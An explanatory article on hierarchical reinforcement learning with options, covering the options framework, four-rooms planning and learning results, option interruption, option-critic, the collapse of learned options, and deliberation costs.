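# Options and hierarchical reinforcement learning: why learned skills overlap and why the policy that selects them is hard to inspect

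## Options, and the policy that chooses among them

Hierarchical reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to act on more than one timescale. One part of the agent carries out skills that last for many steps, such as walking to a door or picking up a cup, and a higher part decides which skill to run next. Most researchers describe such agents using the vocabulary of *options*. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) introduced it in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* as a minimal extension of ordinary reinforcement learning that allows courses of action of any length.

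Hierarchical agents are attractive partly because a person might be able to follow what they are doing, since a handful of named skills is easier to read than thousands of motor commands. But agents that learn their own skills tend to end up with sets unlike those an engineer would design, in which several skills do the same job, have similar goals, or affect many things at once. Emunds, Blüml and colleagues (2026) write in *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* that options agents learn autonomously "are often entangled or have overlapping goals", and that the policy that selects among them remains opaque.

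### States, rewards and values

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent observes the *state* of its environment at each time step and takes an *action*. The environment then returns the next state and a number called the *reward*. The usual mathematical model, a Markov decision process (MDP), assumes that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. A *policy*, written π, gives the probability of taking each available action in each state.

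Reward that comes later usually counts for less. A *discount rate* γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks it once for every step of delay, and the *value* of a state under a policy is the discounted reward that the agent can expect from there on:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = E_{\pi}\left[\,r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots\,\right]$$

Here r₁ is the reward for the agent's first step from s, r₂ is the reward for the second, and so on. E_π is the average over everything that may happen while the agent follows π.

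Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates the effect of γ with three cells in a column and an exit at either end. The agent can move up or down. Entering the bottom exit gives a reward of 1, and every other move gives 0. If γ = 0.9 and the agent always moves down, the lowest cell has value 1, the middle cell 0.9 and the top cell 0.81. Going up from the middle cell before turning round adds two steps, so that choice is worth only 0.729. With γ = 1 the detour doesn't lower the value, so the agent has no reason to hurry. With γ = 0 only the next reward counts, so only the lowest cell has any value. The value of taking a given action in a given state, such as the 0.729 for going up from the middle cell, is called an *action value* and written Q(s, a). Many learning methods estimate Q and then take the action with the highest estimate.

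### What makes something an option

Every decision in the three-cell example lasts one step. By contrast, Murphy describes a trip from San Francisco to New York, in which the traveller picks an airline, then a way to the airport, and at a much lower level moves individual muscles. An option is a course of action at any of these levels.

Sutton and colleagues define an option by three parts, ⟨I, π, β⟩. The *initiation set* I contains the states in which the agent may start the option. The *internal policy* π picks actions while the option runs. The *termination function* β gives the probability that the option stops in each state. In their example of opening a door, the initiation set contains the states in which a door is present, the internal policy reaches for, grasps and turns the knob, and the termination function ends the option once the door is open. Restricting the initiation set saves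 the designer work. For example, a designer who limits a robot's battery-docking routine to places from which the robot can see the charger doesn't have to specify what the routine should do anywhere else.

In the simplest case, π and β depend only on the current state. This rules out timeouts, such as stopping after fifty steps, because they depend on how long the option has been running. Sutton and colleagues therefore also allow *semi-Markov* options, in which π and β may depend on everything that has happened since the option began, but on nothing earlier.

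A *primitive action*, which is a single-step action of the environment, also fits the definition of an option. Its initiation set is every state in which the action is available, its internal policy always picks that action, and its termination function equals 1 in every state, so it stops after one step. Sutton and colleagues wanted one name for both single-step and multi-step actions, and they chose "option" partly because it does not suggest a particular duration.

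A "skill" is a learned, reusable behaviour. The term is looser than "option" and now more common. Engineers usually train either a separate policy for each option or one shared policy with an extra input, the *skill variable* z, that changes what the policy does. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) point out in their survey of the field, *Discovering Temporal Structure*, that researchers often specify only the part of the option that interests them. Many let every skill start in any state, or stop every skill after a fixed number of steps.

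### Four rooms and eight hallway options

Sutton and colleagues illustrate most of their theory on a small gridworld that researchers still use. Each cell is a state. Walls divide the grid into four rooms, two above and two below. One hallway cell connects each pair of neighbouring rooms, so there are four hallways in all and each room has two.

The agent has four primitive actions: up, down, left and right. Each action moves the agent in the chosen direction with probability 2/3 and in each of the other three directions with probability 1/9. A move into a wall leaves the agent where it was. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, and in the simplest version of the task all other moves give a reward of 0. The discount rate is 0.9. The two recurring goal positions are G1, the right-hand hallway, and G2, in the middle of a room.

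Besides these actions, the designers supply eight *hallway options*, two for each room. Each takes the agent from anywhere in a room to one of that room's two hallways. Its internal policy follows a shortest path to the target hallway while reducing the chance of accidentally entering the other. Its termination function is 0 inside the room and 1 outside it, including in the hallways. Its initiation set is the room plus the non-target hallway, so an agent that has just entered through one hallway can head straight for the other.

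### Choose, run, stop, choose again

The *selection policy*, written µ, chooses which option to start. For each state, it assigns a probability to every option that can start there. Other papers call it a policy over options, a meta-policy, a meta-controller, a manager or a router.

Suppose the agent starts in the upper-left corner and the goal is G1. The selection policy picks the option that leads to the hallway on the room's right. That option's internal policy chooses every move, correcting for slips, until the agent enters the hallway. There the termination function equals 1, so the option stops and control returns to the selection policy. That policy then picks the upper-right room's option for the right-hand hallway, and when that option stops, the agent is at the goal. If a slip had carried the agent into the wrong hallway, the option would also have ended, and the selection policy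 would have chosen again from there. Without such a slip, the journey takes two selections, whereas a policy over primitive actions would choose an action at every step.

A selection policy and its options together produce a policy over primitive actions, which Sutton and colleagues call the *flat policy*, flat(µ). Its choice of action can depend on which option is running as well as on the current state. In the middle of the upper-left room, for example, an agent heading for the right-hand door moves right, while an agent in the same cell heading for the lower door moves down. Sutton and colleagues give the example of picking up an object and putting one down, which can pass through the same intermediate state but require opposite movements there. Explaining a single movement therefore requires knowing which option is running and why the selection policy chose it, perhaps many steps earlier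 and in a different state.

Running each option to its end is a design choice that can lower returns. Liu and Jing (2026), in *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, separate when a subtask counts as finished from when the agent may choose again. In their gridworld, each step gives a reward of −1, so fewer steps mean a higher return. A selection policy optimised for running each subtask to its end takes 12 steps on average when run that way, and 11 when the agent may choose again at every step. A policy optimised for choosing at every step takes 8 steps when run that way, but 14 when each subtask must run to its end. How good a selection policy is therefore depends on how the agent executes it. Liu and Jing prove that, in a two-level hierarchy, switching to choosing at every step does not lower the return if the selection policy was optimal for the way it ran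 before. In deeper hierarchies it can, because lower tasks may pursue their own rewards. One of their two training methods still runs each subtask to its end while collecting data, because this takes the agent to places that a series of independent moves would rarely reach.

### Older hierarchies, and what people want from them

Planning programs of the 1970s and 1980s used *macro-operators*, fixed sequences of actions that a planner could treat as a unit. An option's internal policy responds to each new state, whereas a macro-operator takes the same actions whatever happens, so it is of little use in a gridworld where one move in three goes the wrong way. In the late 1990s Parr and Russell proposed *hierarchies of abstract machines*, in which a designer writes a partial program for the agent as a set of finite state machines and leaves some choices to be learned. For example, the program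 might require a robot to carry any object it picks up to a door, but let the robot learn which object to pick up.

A third scheme, MAXQ, appeared in 1998 and, like the other two, relies on a person to supply the structure. The programmer specifies a tree of subtasks, each with a test for being finished and a local reward, and the agent learns how to carry them out. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 2008) explains that options in their basic form require a complete policy for every subtask, which can be hard to write, while MAXQ instead requires the programmer to guess how desirable each possible end state is.

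Klissarov and colleagues group the hoped-for benefits of hierarchy into exploration, credit assignment, transfer, planning and interpretability. In the four rooms, for example, an agent that commits to reaching a hallway will explore more of the grid than one that moves at random from cell to cell. For some years, exploration seemed to account for most of the benefit. In *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) tested the claimed benefits separately on walking, navigation and manipulation tasks and traced most of the gain to better exploration. They then gave non-hierarchical agents exploration techniques modelled on hierarchy, and those agents did about as well as the hierarchical ones.

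Credit assignment means working out which earlier decisions led to a reward. Dietterich explains that information about reward has to travel backward along the agent's path, so long paths slow learning. A path of two options is shorter than a path of fifteen moves. Newer evidence suggests that path length matters even when the agent does no exploring. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) studied offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns only from a fixed recording. They gave four standard methods up to a billion recorded transitions on four hard simulated robot tasks, and no method solved all four tasks. Larger networks did not fix this for the strongest method. Methods that shortened the horizon did much better.

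A toy problem helps show why. The agent must get a long series of two-way choices right, and any mistake sends it back to the start. As the series grew from 256 choices to 4,096, the performance of a learner that passed value estimates back one step at a time declined faster than that of one that passed them back 64 steps at a time. The one-step learner builds each estimate on the next, so errors accumulate. Exploration cannot explain any of this. But some of the remedies that worked, including the 64-step one, involve no hierarchy, so the finding supports shortening horizons in general, with hierarchy as one way to do so.

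The advantage also appears to hold in large-scale training. In *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments*, Henaff, Fujimoto and colleagues (2025) trained hierarchical agents on 30 billion frames of the dungeon game NetHack, and these agents clearly outperformed flat ones. Training at this scale required an algorithm about 35 times faster than earlier hierarchical ones.

The remaining benefits are transfer, easier planning and interpretability. An agent that has learned to open doors in one building need not learn it again in the next. Planning gets easier because a model that predicts where an option will end needs fewer predictions to cover the same stretch of time, so errors have fewer chances to build up. A person can also understand "reach the stairs" but not a list of joint forces, although Klissarov and colleagues add that not every hierarchical method produces behaviour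 that people can interpret.

Options do not raise the best performance an agent can achieve. Primitive actions alone can always express an optimal policy, while an agent restricted to a fixed set of options may be unable to. Klissarov and colleagues give the example of a stuck door that needs an unusual push and jiggle, which a ready-made door-opening skill does not include. Finding good options can also take more data and computation than solving the task directly, so it makes most sense for an agent that will face many tasks and can reuse its skills.

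### Three kinds of trouble with learned skills

The literature uses "entangled" for more than one fault. Emunds and colleagues use it for options that overlap, while *Disentangled Unsupervised Skill Discovery for Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Stone and colleagues, 2024) uses it for a skill variable that changes several parts of the state at once. Separate names would help, because fixing one fault may do nothing for the other.

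*Behavioural overlap* means that two or more skills do the same thing in the same states. In those states, the extra skills add nothing, and someone who sees the selection policy switch from one skill to another may look for a reason that does not exist.

Skills have *overlapping goals* when the same states satisfy their target conditions, or when their goals include the same irrelevant details. Someone told to be in the kitchen and someone told to be by the fridge can both comply by standing at the fridge. If both instructions also required the hall light to be on, they would share an irrelevant detail. Skills can have overlapping goals without overlapping in behaviour. In the four rooms, each hallway is the target of two options, one from the room on either side, but no cell belongs to both initiation sets. Skills with different goals can also overlap in behaviour. A room's two options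 lead to different hallways, but in some cells the same move brings the agent closer to both.

*Entangled effects* arise when one skill variable changes several *state factors* (parts of the state that can be described separately) at once. In an example from Hu and colleagues, a single variable alters a car's speed, steering and headlights together, which makes it extremely hard for an agent to learn to switch on the lights while holding its speed and direction. How serious this is depends on the task and on how the designer divides up the state. A hallway option changes the agent's row and column together, but this causes no problem because no task in the four rooms requires changing one without the other. Some effects are also impossible to separate, as when moving an object requires moving a tool. Skills can have entangled effects even when their behaviours don't overlap. Every setting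 of the driving variable could produce a different mixture of speed, steering and lights, and the agent could still have no way to work the headlights alone.

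## Planning and learning with a fixed set of options

An agent that already has its options must still work out which one to run in each state. Most of the mathematics for this is older than options and comes from the theory of *semi-Markov decision processes* (SMDPs), in which actions take varying amounts of time. Sutton and colleagues proved that, for any MDP and any fixed set of options defined on it, the process of choosing an option, running it until it stops and choosing again is an SMDP.

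### Why options form a semi-Markov process

An SMDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, an expected discounted reward for each action in each state, and a joint probability distribution over the next state and the time taken to get there. The proof shows that an MDP with options has all four. The SMDP's states are the MDP's states, and its actions are the options.

Suppose an agent starts option o in state s. The option's internal policy and termination function depend only on what has happened since the option started, and the environment's response to each action depends only on the current state and that action. So s and o determine the probability of every possible run of the option, and therefore the expected reward and the distribution of the end state and duration, regardless of what happened before s. This also holds for options with a time limit, because the time is counted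 from the option's start.

Sutton and colleagues say that the theorem follows more or less directly from the definitions, and Parr had already proved a very similar result in detail. The theorem is valuable because planning and learning methods for SMDPs, along with their convergence guarantees, immediately apply to options. Klissarov and colleagues point out that this depends on running each option until it terminates.

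The theorem does not guarantee that the options are good. *Option-GRPO* (2026) applies the theorem to a language model that writes code. Each token (a word or piece of a word) is an action, and the state is the request plus the code written so far. The options are stretches of code with a maximum length, which makes them semi-Markov, so the theorem holds. The paper acknowledges that this shows only that choosing among the options is a well-posed problem.

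### What an option's model predicts

To plan, an agent needs a model that predicts the consequences of each option. One part of the model is the discounted reward that the agent can expect while the option runs:

$$r_s^o = E\left[\,r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \dots + \gamma^{k-1} r_k\,\right]$$

Here k is the number of steps until option o stops, which may vary from run to run. The other part predicts where the option will end:

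$$p_{ss'}^o = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, p(s', k)$$

In this sum, p(s′, k) is the probability that the option, started in s, stops in s′ after exactly k steps. Because each term is discounted, the sum is not an ordinary probability. It depends on both how likely the option is to stop in s′ and how long it takes to get there. With γ = 0.9, an option that is certain to reach a hallway in four steps has an entry of 0.9⁴, or about 0.656, for that hallway. If it needed ten steps, the entry would be about 0.349.

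A model of an option needs to predict the discount and the end state together. *Escaping the One-Step Trap* (Luo and Li, 2026) trains neural networks to predict the outcomes of options, and describes an option that either reaches a rewarding doorway in 4 steps or wanders until it times out after 64. Suppose the two outcomes are equally likely, the doorway is worth 1 and the timeout is worth 0. With γ = 0.9, the option is worth half of 0.9⁴, or 0.328. A model that predicts the average discount and the average end value separately would multiply 0.329 by 0.5 and get 0.164, half the correct value, because the separate averages omit the fact that the fast runs are the ones that reach the doorway. On a task with a risky shortcut, planners using separate predictions did 29 percentage points worse than planners whose predictions of duration and reward took the end state into account.

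### Planning room by room

A *Bellman equation* expresses the value of a state in terms of the values of the states that may follow it. For a selection policy µ it reads:

$$V^{\mu}(s) = \sum_{o} \mu(s, o)\left[\,r_s^o + \sum_{s'} p_{ss'}^o\, V^{\mu}(s')\right]$$

The discount rate doesn't appear separately because the end-state prediction already contains it. To find the best value that an agent can achieve with a given set of options O, Sutton and colleagues replace the average over options with a maximum:

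$$V_O^*(s) = \max_{o}\left[\,r_s^o + \sum_{s'} p_{ss'}^o\, V_O^*(s')\right]$$

*Value iteration* turns this equation into a planning method. The planner starts with a guess of every state's value, computes the right-hand side for each state to get a better guess, and repeats.

Sutton and colleagues tried this in the four rooms with the goal at G1, the right-hand hallway. They set the value of the goal to 1 and every other value to 0. When the planner used only the four primitive actions, the region with accurate values grew by one cell per iteration, and after two iterations most of the grid still had a value of 0. When it used only the hallway options, the values were accurate throughout the two rooms next to the goal after one iteration and throughout the grid after two. The values still changed slightly after that, but the planner already had a complete optimal policy. Each iteration also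 took less computation, because the planner compared two options per cell instead of four actions, and each option had two possible end states instead of four.

This was a favourable case, because the goal was also the target of some of the options. G2, by contrast, lies in the middle of a room, where no hallway option stops, so Sutton and colleagues let the planner use the primitive actions as well. For two iterations, accurate values spread from the goal one cell at a time. Then they reached a hallway, and the hallway options spread them across whole rooms. By the fourth iteration the values were close to correct everywhere, whereas with primitive actions alone they would have reached only the cells within three steps of the goal.

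Without the primitive actions, the best an agent can do about G2 is to run back and forth between hallways, and it reaches the goal only by chance. This is why the best plan over options can fall short of the best plan over actions. If the option models are correct, though, the agent achieves V*_O, the value the planner computed, when it carries out the plan. Methods that simplify planning by merging states generally cannot guarantee this, even with correct models.

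The choice of destinations matters in larger problems too. Luo and Li ran their planners on several tasks, including PinPad and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Every planner failed every time on both when the options behaved randomly, but success on PinPad rose to about 90% when the options reached the necessary subgoals. Options that only headed in some direction ran for about 56 steps, as long as the useful ones, and still scored zero on PinPad, so duration did not explain the difference.

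### Learning option values from experience

An agent without option models can learn by trial and error instead. *Q-learning* is a standard method that keeps an estimate of each action value and corrects it after each action. The version for options makes one correction each time an option stops:

$$Q(s,o) \leftarrow Q(s,o) + \alpha\left[\,r + \gamma^k \max_{o'} Q(s',o') - Q(s,o)\right]$$

Q(s, o) is the estimated value of starting option o in state s. The option ran for k steps, collected discounted reward r, and stopped in s′. The *step size* α sets how far the estimate moves towards the new evidence.

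Suppose an option runs for 4 steps without reward and stops in a hallway where the best available option has a value of 1. The old estimate is 0, the discount rate is 0.9 and the step size is 1/8. The new estimate is:

$$0 + \tfrac{1}{8}\left[\,0 + 0.9^4 \times 1 - 0\,\right] = \tfrac{1}{8} \times 0.656 = 0.082$$

A second identical run would raise the estimate to 0.154, and further runs would bring it towards 0.656. An agent that learned about single actions, starting with estimates of 0, would make the same four moves but change only its estimate for the last one. It would have to repeat the route three more times before its estimate for the move from the starting cell rose above 0.

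Sutton and colleagues tested this method in the four rooms, starting the agent in the upper-left corner. It usually took the option with the highest estimate but chose at random 10% of the time. Agents with hallway options reached the goal much sooner than the agent with only actions, even in the first episode. With the goal at G1, they stayed faster throughout, probably because an agent that makes fewer choices also makes fewer random ones. With the goal at G2, the agent with only hallway options ended up worst, for the reason given earlier. The agent with both options and actions had a smaller advantage than at G1.

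### Stopping an option early

All of these methods treat options as what Sutton and colleagues call "opaque indivisible units". The agent starts an option, waits for it to stop and records the result. Standard SMDP theory allows nothing more, because its actions have no known internal structure. But an option is a policy over the primitive actions of an MDP, so an agent can examine it while it runs, learn from its individual steps and change it. Sutton and colleagues regard the theorem as a foundation and consider the methods that use this internal structure more interesting.

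One such method is to interrupt an option before it would normally stop. While option o is running, the agent can compare two values it already has: Q^µ(s, o), the value of continuing with o from the current state s, and V^µ(s), the value of choosing again. If continuing is worth less, the agent stops the option and chooses again. According to the *interruption theorem*, an agent that does this gets at least as much expected reward from every state as one that always lets its options finish. It gets strictly more from any state that could lead to an interruption.

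To see why, suppose first that the agent may interrupt only the next option it runs. If it never reaches a state where stopping is better, nothing changes. If it does reach one, stopping raises the value from Q^µ(s, o) to V^µ(s). The agent loses nothing in either case, and the same reasoning applies to each later option.

Sutton and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a navigation task on an open plane. The agent can move a distance of 0.01 in any direction, and each move gives a reward of -1, so it should reach the goal in as few moves as possible. The designers place seven landmarks on the plane, one of them at the goal. Each landmark has an option that moves the agent straight toward it, and the agent can start that option only within a certain distance of the landmark.

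| How the agent travels | Steps to the goal |
|---|---|
| Best plan over landmark options, each run to its end | 600 |
| Same plan, with interruption | 474 |
| Best possible route using primitive actions | 425 |

The uninterrupted agent visits one landmark after another. The interrupting agent turns towards the next landmark as soon as switching has a higher value than continuing, which cuts corners off its path. It recovers 126 of the 175 steps lost by planning with landmarks, without any new planning. But interruption makes an option's name a poorer guide to where the agent will go, because the agent may set out for a landmark and never reach it.

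The gain from interrupting options can be larger when the agent has momentum. In another example, a mass must move from rest at position 0 to rest at position 2. One option brings it to rest at position 1. The other, available anywhere beyond 0.5, brings it to rest at position 2. If each option must finish, the mass has to brake almost to a standstill halfway, and the trip takes more than 200 steps. If the agent can interrupt the first option and switch to the second, the trip takes 121 steps.

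Sutton and colleagues say the improvement takes almost no extra computation, because comparing stored values takes far less than computing them. An agent that has to search for its next option needs more. The planner that Luo and Li use compares 64 possible sequences of options at every decision. Having it follow each option to its end, rather than plan again after every step, reduced the computation per episode by a factor of 25 to 27. Klissarov and colleagues describe a compromise in which the agent reconsiders only every few steps. They add that the theorem assumes fixed options. If the agent is still learning when its options should stop, unrestricted interruption can shrink them all to single steps.

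### Learning from every step

Q-learning over options is wasteful in the form given above. A ten-step run produces one correction, for the state in which the option began. But if the option is Markov, meaning that its behaviour depends only on the current state, then at every step along the way the agent is in the same position as if it had just started the option there. Each of those steps can therefore teach it something about the option. *Intra-option learning* makes use of them, and it also applies each step to options that were not running. After every primitive action, the agent updates every option that would have chosen the same action in that state:

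$$Q(s,o) \leftarrow Q(s,o) + \alpha\left[\,r + \gamma\, U(s',o) - Q(s,o)\right]$$

$$U(s',o) = (1-\beta(s'))\,Q(s',o) + \beta(s')\max_{o'} Q(s',o')$$

Here r is the reward for that single action, and U(s′, o) is the value of arriving in s′ with option o under way. The option continues with probability 1 − β(s′); otherwise it stops and the agent picks the best option available.

Suppose the agent moves right from a cell in the upper-left room. It updates the primitive action and whichever of the room's two hallway options would also have moved right from that cell. Behavioural overlap saves data here because one move provides evidence about several options, although the same overlap makes a switch between skills hard to interpret.

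An agent can even learn the value of an option that it never runs. Sutton and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the correct values for any set of Markov options whose internal policies always choose the same action in the same state. The agent only has to keep trying every action in every state. In a test in the four rooms, the agent chose at random among the four primitive actions and never selected a hallway option, but its estimates for the hallway options still approached the correct values.

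An agent can also learn option models by updating them at every step. In another four-rooms test, agents learned models of the eight hallway options while choosing randomly among options and actions. The agent that updated its models at every step learned significantly faster than one that waited for each option to stop. Updating at every step also lets an agent learn about options that never stop. This method doesn't work in general for semi-Markov options, such as those with a time limit, which may have to finish before the agent can evaluate them.

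### When extra options slow the planner down

A narrow set of options can rule out the best plan. Keeping the primitive actions avoids this, but Sutton and colleagues warn that freely adding options to them can make planning slower. In *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Abel explains that one reason is that the agent then has more possibilities to search at every decision.

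The total number of operations in value iteration is the number per iteration times the number of iterations. Wan and Sutton (2022), in *Toward Discovering Options that Achieve Faster Planning*, note that the operations per iteration grow with the average number of options available per state, while the number of iterations is closely related to how many options a good plan uses in sequence. A new option speeds up planning if it shortens plans enough to offset the extra operations in every state where it can start. Small initiation sets reduce those extra operations, as in Wan and Sutton's example of an agent that doesn't need to consider how to find food when it is full.

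Sutton and colleagues base their warning partly on *Hierarchical Solution of Markov Decision Processes using Macro-actions* (Hauskrecht, Meuleau and colleagues, 2013), which first appeared in 1998. Its macro-actions are options that run within one region, such as a room, and stop when the agent leaves it. In a maze with 121 states and 11 rooms, a planning iteration took 0.045 seconds with primitive actions and 0.12 seconds when macro-actions were added. It took 0.019 seconds with macro-actions alone, planning only for the states at the borders between rooms.

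The number of iterations can rise as well. Hauskrecht and colleagues report that if the initial values are too high everywhere, a planner with additional options needs at least as many iterations as one without them. The planner takes the maximum over the available choices, so adding options never lowers its estimates, even when they need to come down. Abel cites later work in which Mann and colleagues similarly found that how much options speed up planning depends on how long the options run, how good their policies are and whether the initial values are too low.

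Building the options also takes time. Hauskrecht and colleagues gave their planner 25 randomly chosen goals in the same maze. It planned cell by cell in the room containing the goal and used macro-actions everywhere else. This reduced the average planning time from 5.94 to 4.89 seconds, but preparing the macro-actions took 24.47 seconds, so the method saved time overall only from about the 24th task onward. The routes were also slightly worse, with an average cost of 10.72 compared with 9.96.

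Options can slow learning as well as planning. Abel summarises experiments by Jong and colleagues in which Q-learning with subgoal options did about as well as Q-learning that had no options but reused stored experience. Learning took longer when they combined options with a method that explores by assuming unfamiliar choices are good.

Choosing the best options for a planner is computationally hard. In *Finding Options that Minimize Planning Time*, Jinnai, Abel and colleagues (2018) looked for the smallest set of options that lets value iteration finish within a given number of iterations. They considered only options that start in one particular state and end in another, and assumed that the planner already had their models. Even so, they proved the problem NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. The problem remains NP-hard when actions have no random effects, and finding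 a set close to the smallest is also hard. They devised approximate methods, but these take more computation than solving the original task, so they recommend them only as a standard for judging options found in other ways.

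## Options learned from the task reward

The methods in the previous section need someone to supply the options. Bacon, Harb and Precup (2016), in *The Option-Critic Architecture*, showed how an agent can learn its options while it learns the task. The designer chooses only the number of options, and the agent learns from the task reward alone what each option does, when it stops and when to run it. Earlier methods for learning options mostly identified useful states first and then trained a policy to reach each one.

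### How option-critic works

Every option has an internal policy with parameters θ and a termination function with parameters ϑ, all of them adjustable. In a gridworld these parameters can be separate numbers for each cell, and in a video game they are weights in a neural network. Bacon and colleagues leave out initiation sets, so every option can start in every state. In their gridworld tests, the selection policy learns by the intra-option method described earlier and usually picks the option with the highest estimated value. The policies and termination functions form the *actor*, and the value estimates that guide them form the *critic*.

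The parameters change by *gradient ascent*. A gradient gives the change in expected return that would follow from a slight change in each parameter, and the agent keeps moving the parameters a little in the direction that raises the return. For the internal policies, Bacon and colleagues prove that the gradient is:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta} = \sum_{s,o} d(s,o) \sum_a \frac{\partial \pi_o(a \mid s)}{\partial \theta}\, Q_U(s,o,a)$$

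J is the expected discounted return, and d(s, o) measures how often the agent is in state s with option o running, with later visits counting for less. Q_U(s, o, a) is the value of taking action a in state s while o is running. It equals the immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of U(s′, o), the value of arriving in the next state s′ with o still running. An option therefore becomes more likely to take actions that lead to more reward over the rest of the task, including after the option stops.

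The gradient for the termination functions is:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \vartheta} = -\sum_{s',o} d(s',o)\, \frac{\partial \beta_o(s')}{\partial \vartheta}\, A(s',o), \qquad A(s',o) = Q(s',o) - V(s')$$

Here d(s′, o) counts arrivals in s′ with option o running, and A is the *advantage* of carrying on with o over choosing again. If carrying on is worth 0.70 and choosing again is worth 0.75, the advantage is −0.05. Its minus sign cancels the one in the update, so the option becomes more likely to stop in that state. If carrying on were worth 0.80, the option would become less likely to stop. The interruption theorem relies on the same comparison, but uses it to cut an option short rather than to train it.

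Bacon and colleagues tested the method in the four rooms. The goal stayed in the right-hand hallway for 1,000 episodes and then moved to a random cell in the lower-right room. Over 350 runs, agents with four or eight options learned the first task about as fast as two kinds of agent without options, and they recovered faster after the goal moved. Their options stopped most often near the hallways, although nobody had marked these as important. Agents with eight options also beat DQN, an earlier system without options, on three of four Atari video games. When an agent had only two options in Seaquest, one specialised in moving up and the other in moving down.

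The four-rooms test became known as evidence that more options are better. In *When Do Options Help?*, a different paper from their study of semi-Markov suboptimality, Liu and Jing (2026) write that the test's main result is that agents with more options reach the goal faster, and that the gain grows as movement becomes less reliable. From their own experiments, described below, they trace the improvement to something other than skills that last for many steps.

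### Why reward alone does not produce distinct skills

The return is the sum of rewards, which depend on states and primitive actions, regardless of which option chose the actions. A selection policy and its options therefore affect the return only through the flat policy they produce together. Two sets of options that produce the same flat policy give the same return, even if they divide the behavior differently.

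Take the four rooms with the goal in the right-hand hallway. All of the following arrangements can send the agent along the same shortest route:

| Arrangement | What the options do | What the selection policy does |
|---|---|---|
| One option does everything | The first option follows the best route from every cell and never stops; the others never run | Picks the first option once |
| Copies | Every option follows the best route from every cell | Picks any option |
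| Single moves | Each option makes one particular move and stops | Chooses every move |
| One option per room | Each option leads out of one room by the best exit | Picks the option for the current room |

Only the last arrangement resembles what an engineer would design, but it earns no more reward than the others. The copies overlap completely in behaviour. Maximising return does not favour any one arrangement, so the outcome depends on chance factors in training, such as the starting parameters or which option does well first.

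The updates can even push options towards becoming copies of one another. If every option stops after one step, the agent chooses again in the next state, so the value of arriving there is the same whichever option was running. Q_U then no longer depends on the option, and in any given state every option's update favours the same action. The updates can favour different actions for different options only to the extent that options keep running. Consistent with this, *The Termination Critic* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues, 2019) reports that options with sensible stopping points did not all turn into the same policy, even though they all maximised the same reward.

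### Two ways for options to collapse

In practice, learned options tend to become useless in one of two ways. In the first, every option stops after a single step. Bacon and colleagues noticed this and pointed out that it is to be expected, since primitive actions are enough to solve any MDP. Liu and Jing explain why it happens. If the selection policy always picks the best option, the value of choosing again is the value of the best option. No option can have an advantage over the best one, so A is never positive, and the updates can only raise the probability of stopping. Errors make this worse. Harutyunyan and colleagues note that another option will often look better during training only because the value estimates are noisy.

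In the second, opposite collapse, a single option runs for the whole task. Kamat and Precup (2020), in *Diversity Enriched Option-Critic*, attribute this to the same termination rule. An option that falls behind is interrupted quickly and rarely runs again, so it has little chance to improve, while the leading option keeps learning. When they trained agents with two options on simulated walking and running tasks, one option soon took over. They also found that noisy estimates occasionally caused a switch to the neglected option, which could make the simulated body lose its balance.

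Johnson and Weitzenfeld (2025) point out in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots* that the agent becomes an ordinary non-hierarchical learner if its options collapse to single steps or if one option runs permanently. The selection policy makes every decision in the first case and none in the second, so neither case produces a sequence of skills to inspect.

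### Charging the agent for switching

The best-known remedy is a *deliberation cost*, which Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017) derive from bounded rationality in *When Waiting is not an Option*. Because options cannot improve on the best policy over primitive actions, Harb and colleagues argue that a good option must save the agent effort. Choosing an option takes more computation than following one that is already running, so they subtract a penalty η whenever the agent switches options.

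Longer options spread this cost over more steps. If an option continues with probability κ at each step, its average cost per step is (1 − γκ)η. With γ = 0.99, this average is η for an option that always stops after one step and about 0.11η for one that continues with probability 0.9. In the termination gradient, the advantage A becomes A + η. The running option now continues unless choosing again is better by more than η, so small errors in the estimates no longer end it. *The Option-Critic Architecture* already included a fixed margin of 0.01 for this purpose, and Harb and colleagues gave a reason for it.

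They tested the cost on Atari games. Without it, the probability of stopping the current option quickly rose to 100%. With it, the agent in the maze-like game Amidar kept the same option along a corridor and switched at certain intersections, where it had a decision to make. A cost of 0.02 raised the final score from 512 to 880 in Amidar and from 2,625 to 20,100 in Hero. But at 0.03 the Hero score fell to 13,490, and the Breakout score was 363, below the 395 reached without the cost. The effect depends on the size of the cost relative to the game's rewards, so the designer has to find a suitable value by trial and error.

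Johnson and Weitzenfeld measured what happens as the margin grows. They trained a simulated robot with four options in a four-rooms maze, with five runs for each setting:

| Margin | Average option length, in steps | Training steps to converge | Shortest path found, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 91,826 | 31.4 |
| 0.01 | 5.0 | 112,610 | 32.0 |
| 0.05 | 8.7 | 239,665 | 33.8 |
| 0.08 | 45.3 | 500,579 | 50.4 |

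At the top of the table, the options are single moves. At the bottom, one option lasts for most of the route, and training hit its limit of about 500,000 steps. Raising the margin moved the agent from the first kind of collapse towards the second, with a fairly narrow range of useful settings in between. The robot also learned fastest with no margin, when it hardly had options. Harutyunyan and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their four-rooms tests, where options trained with a deliberation cost tended to stop either everywhere or nowhere.

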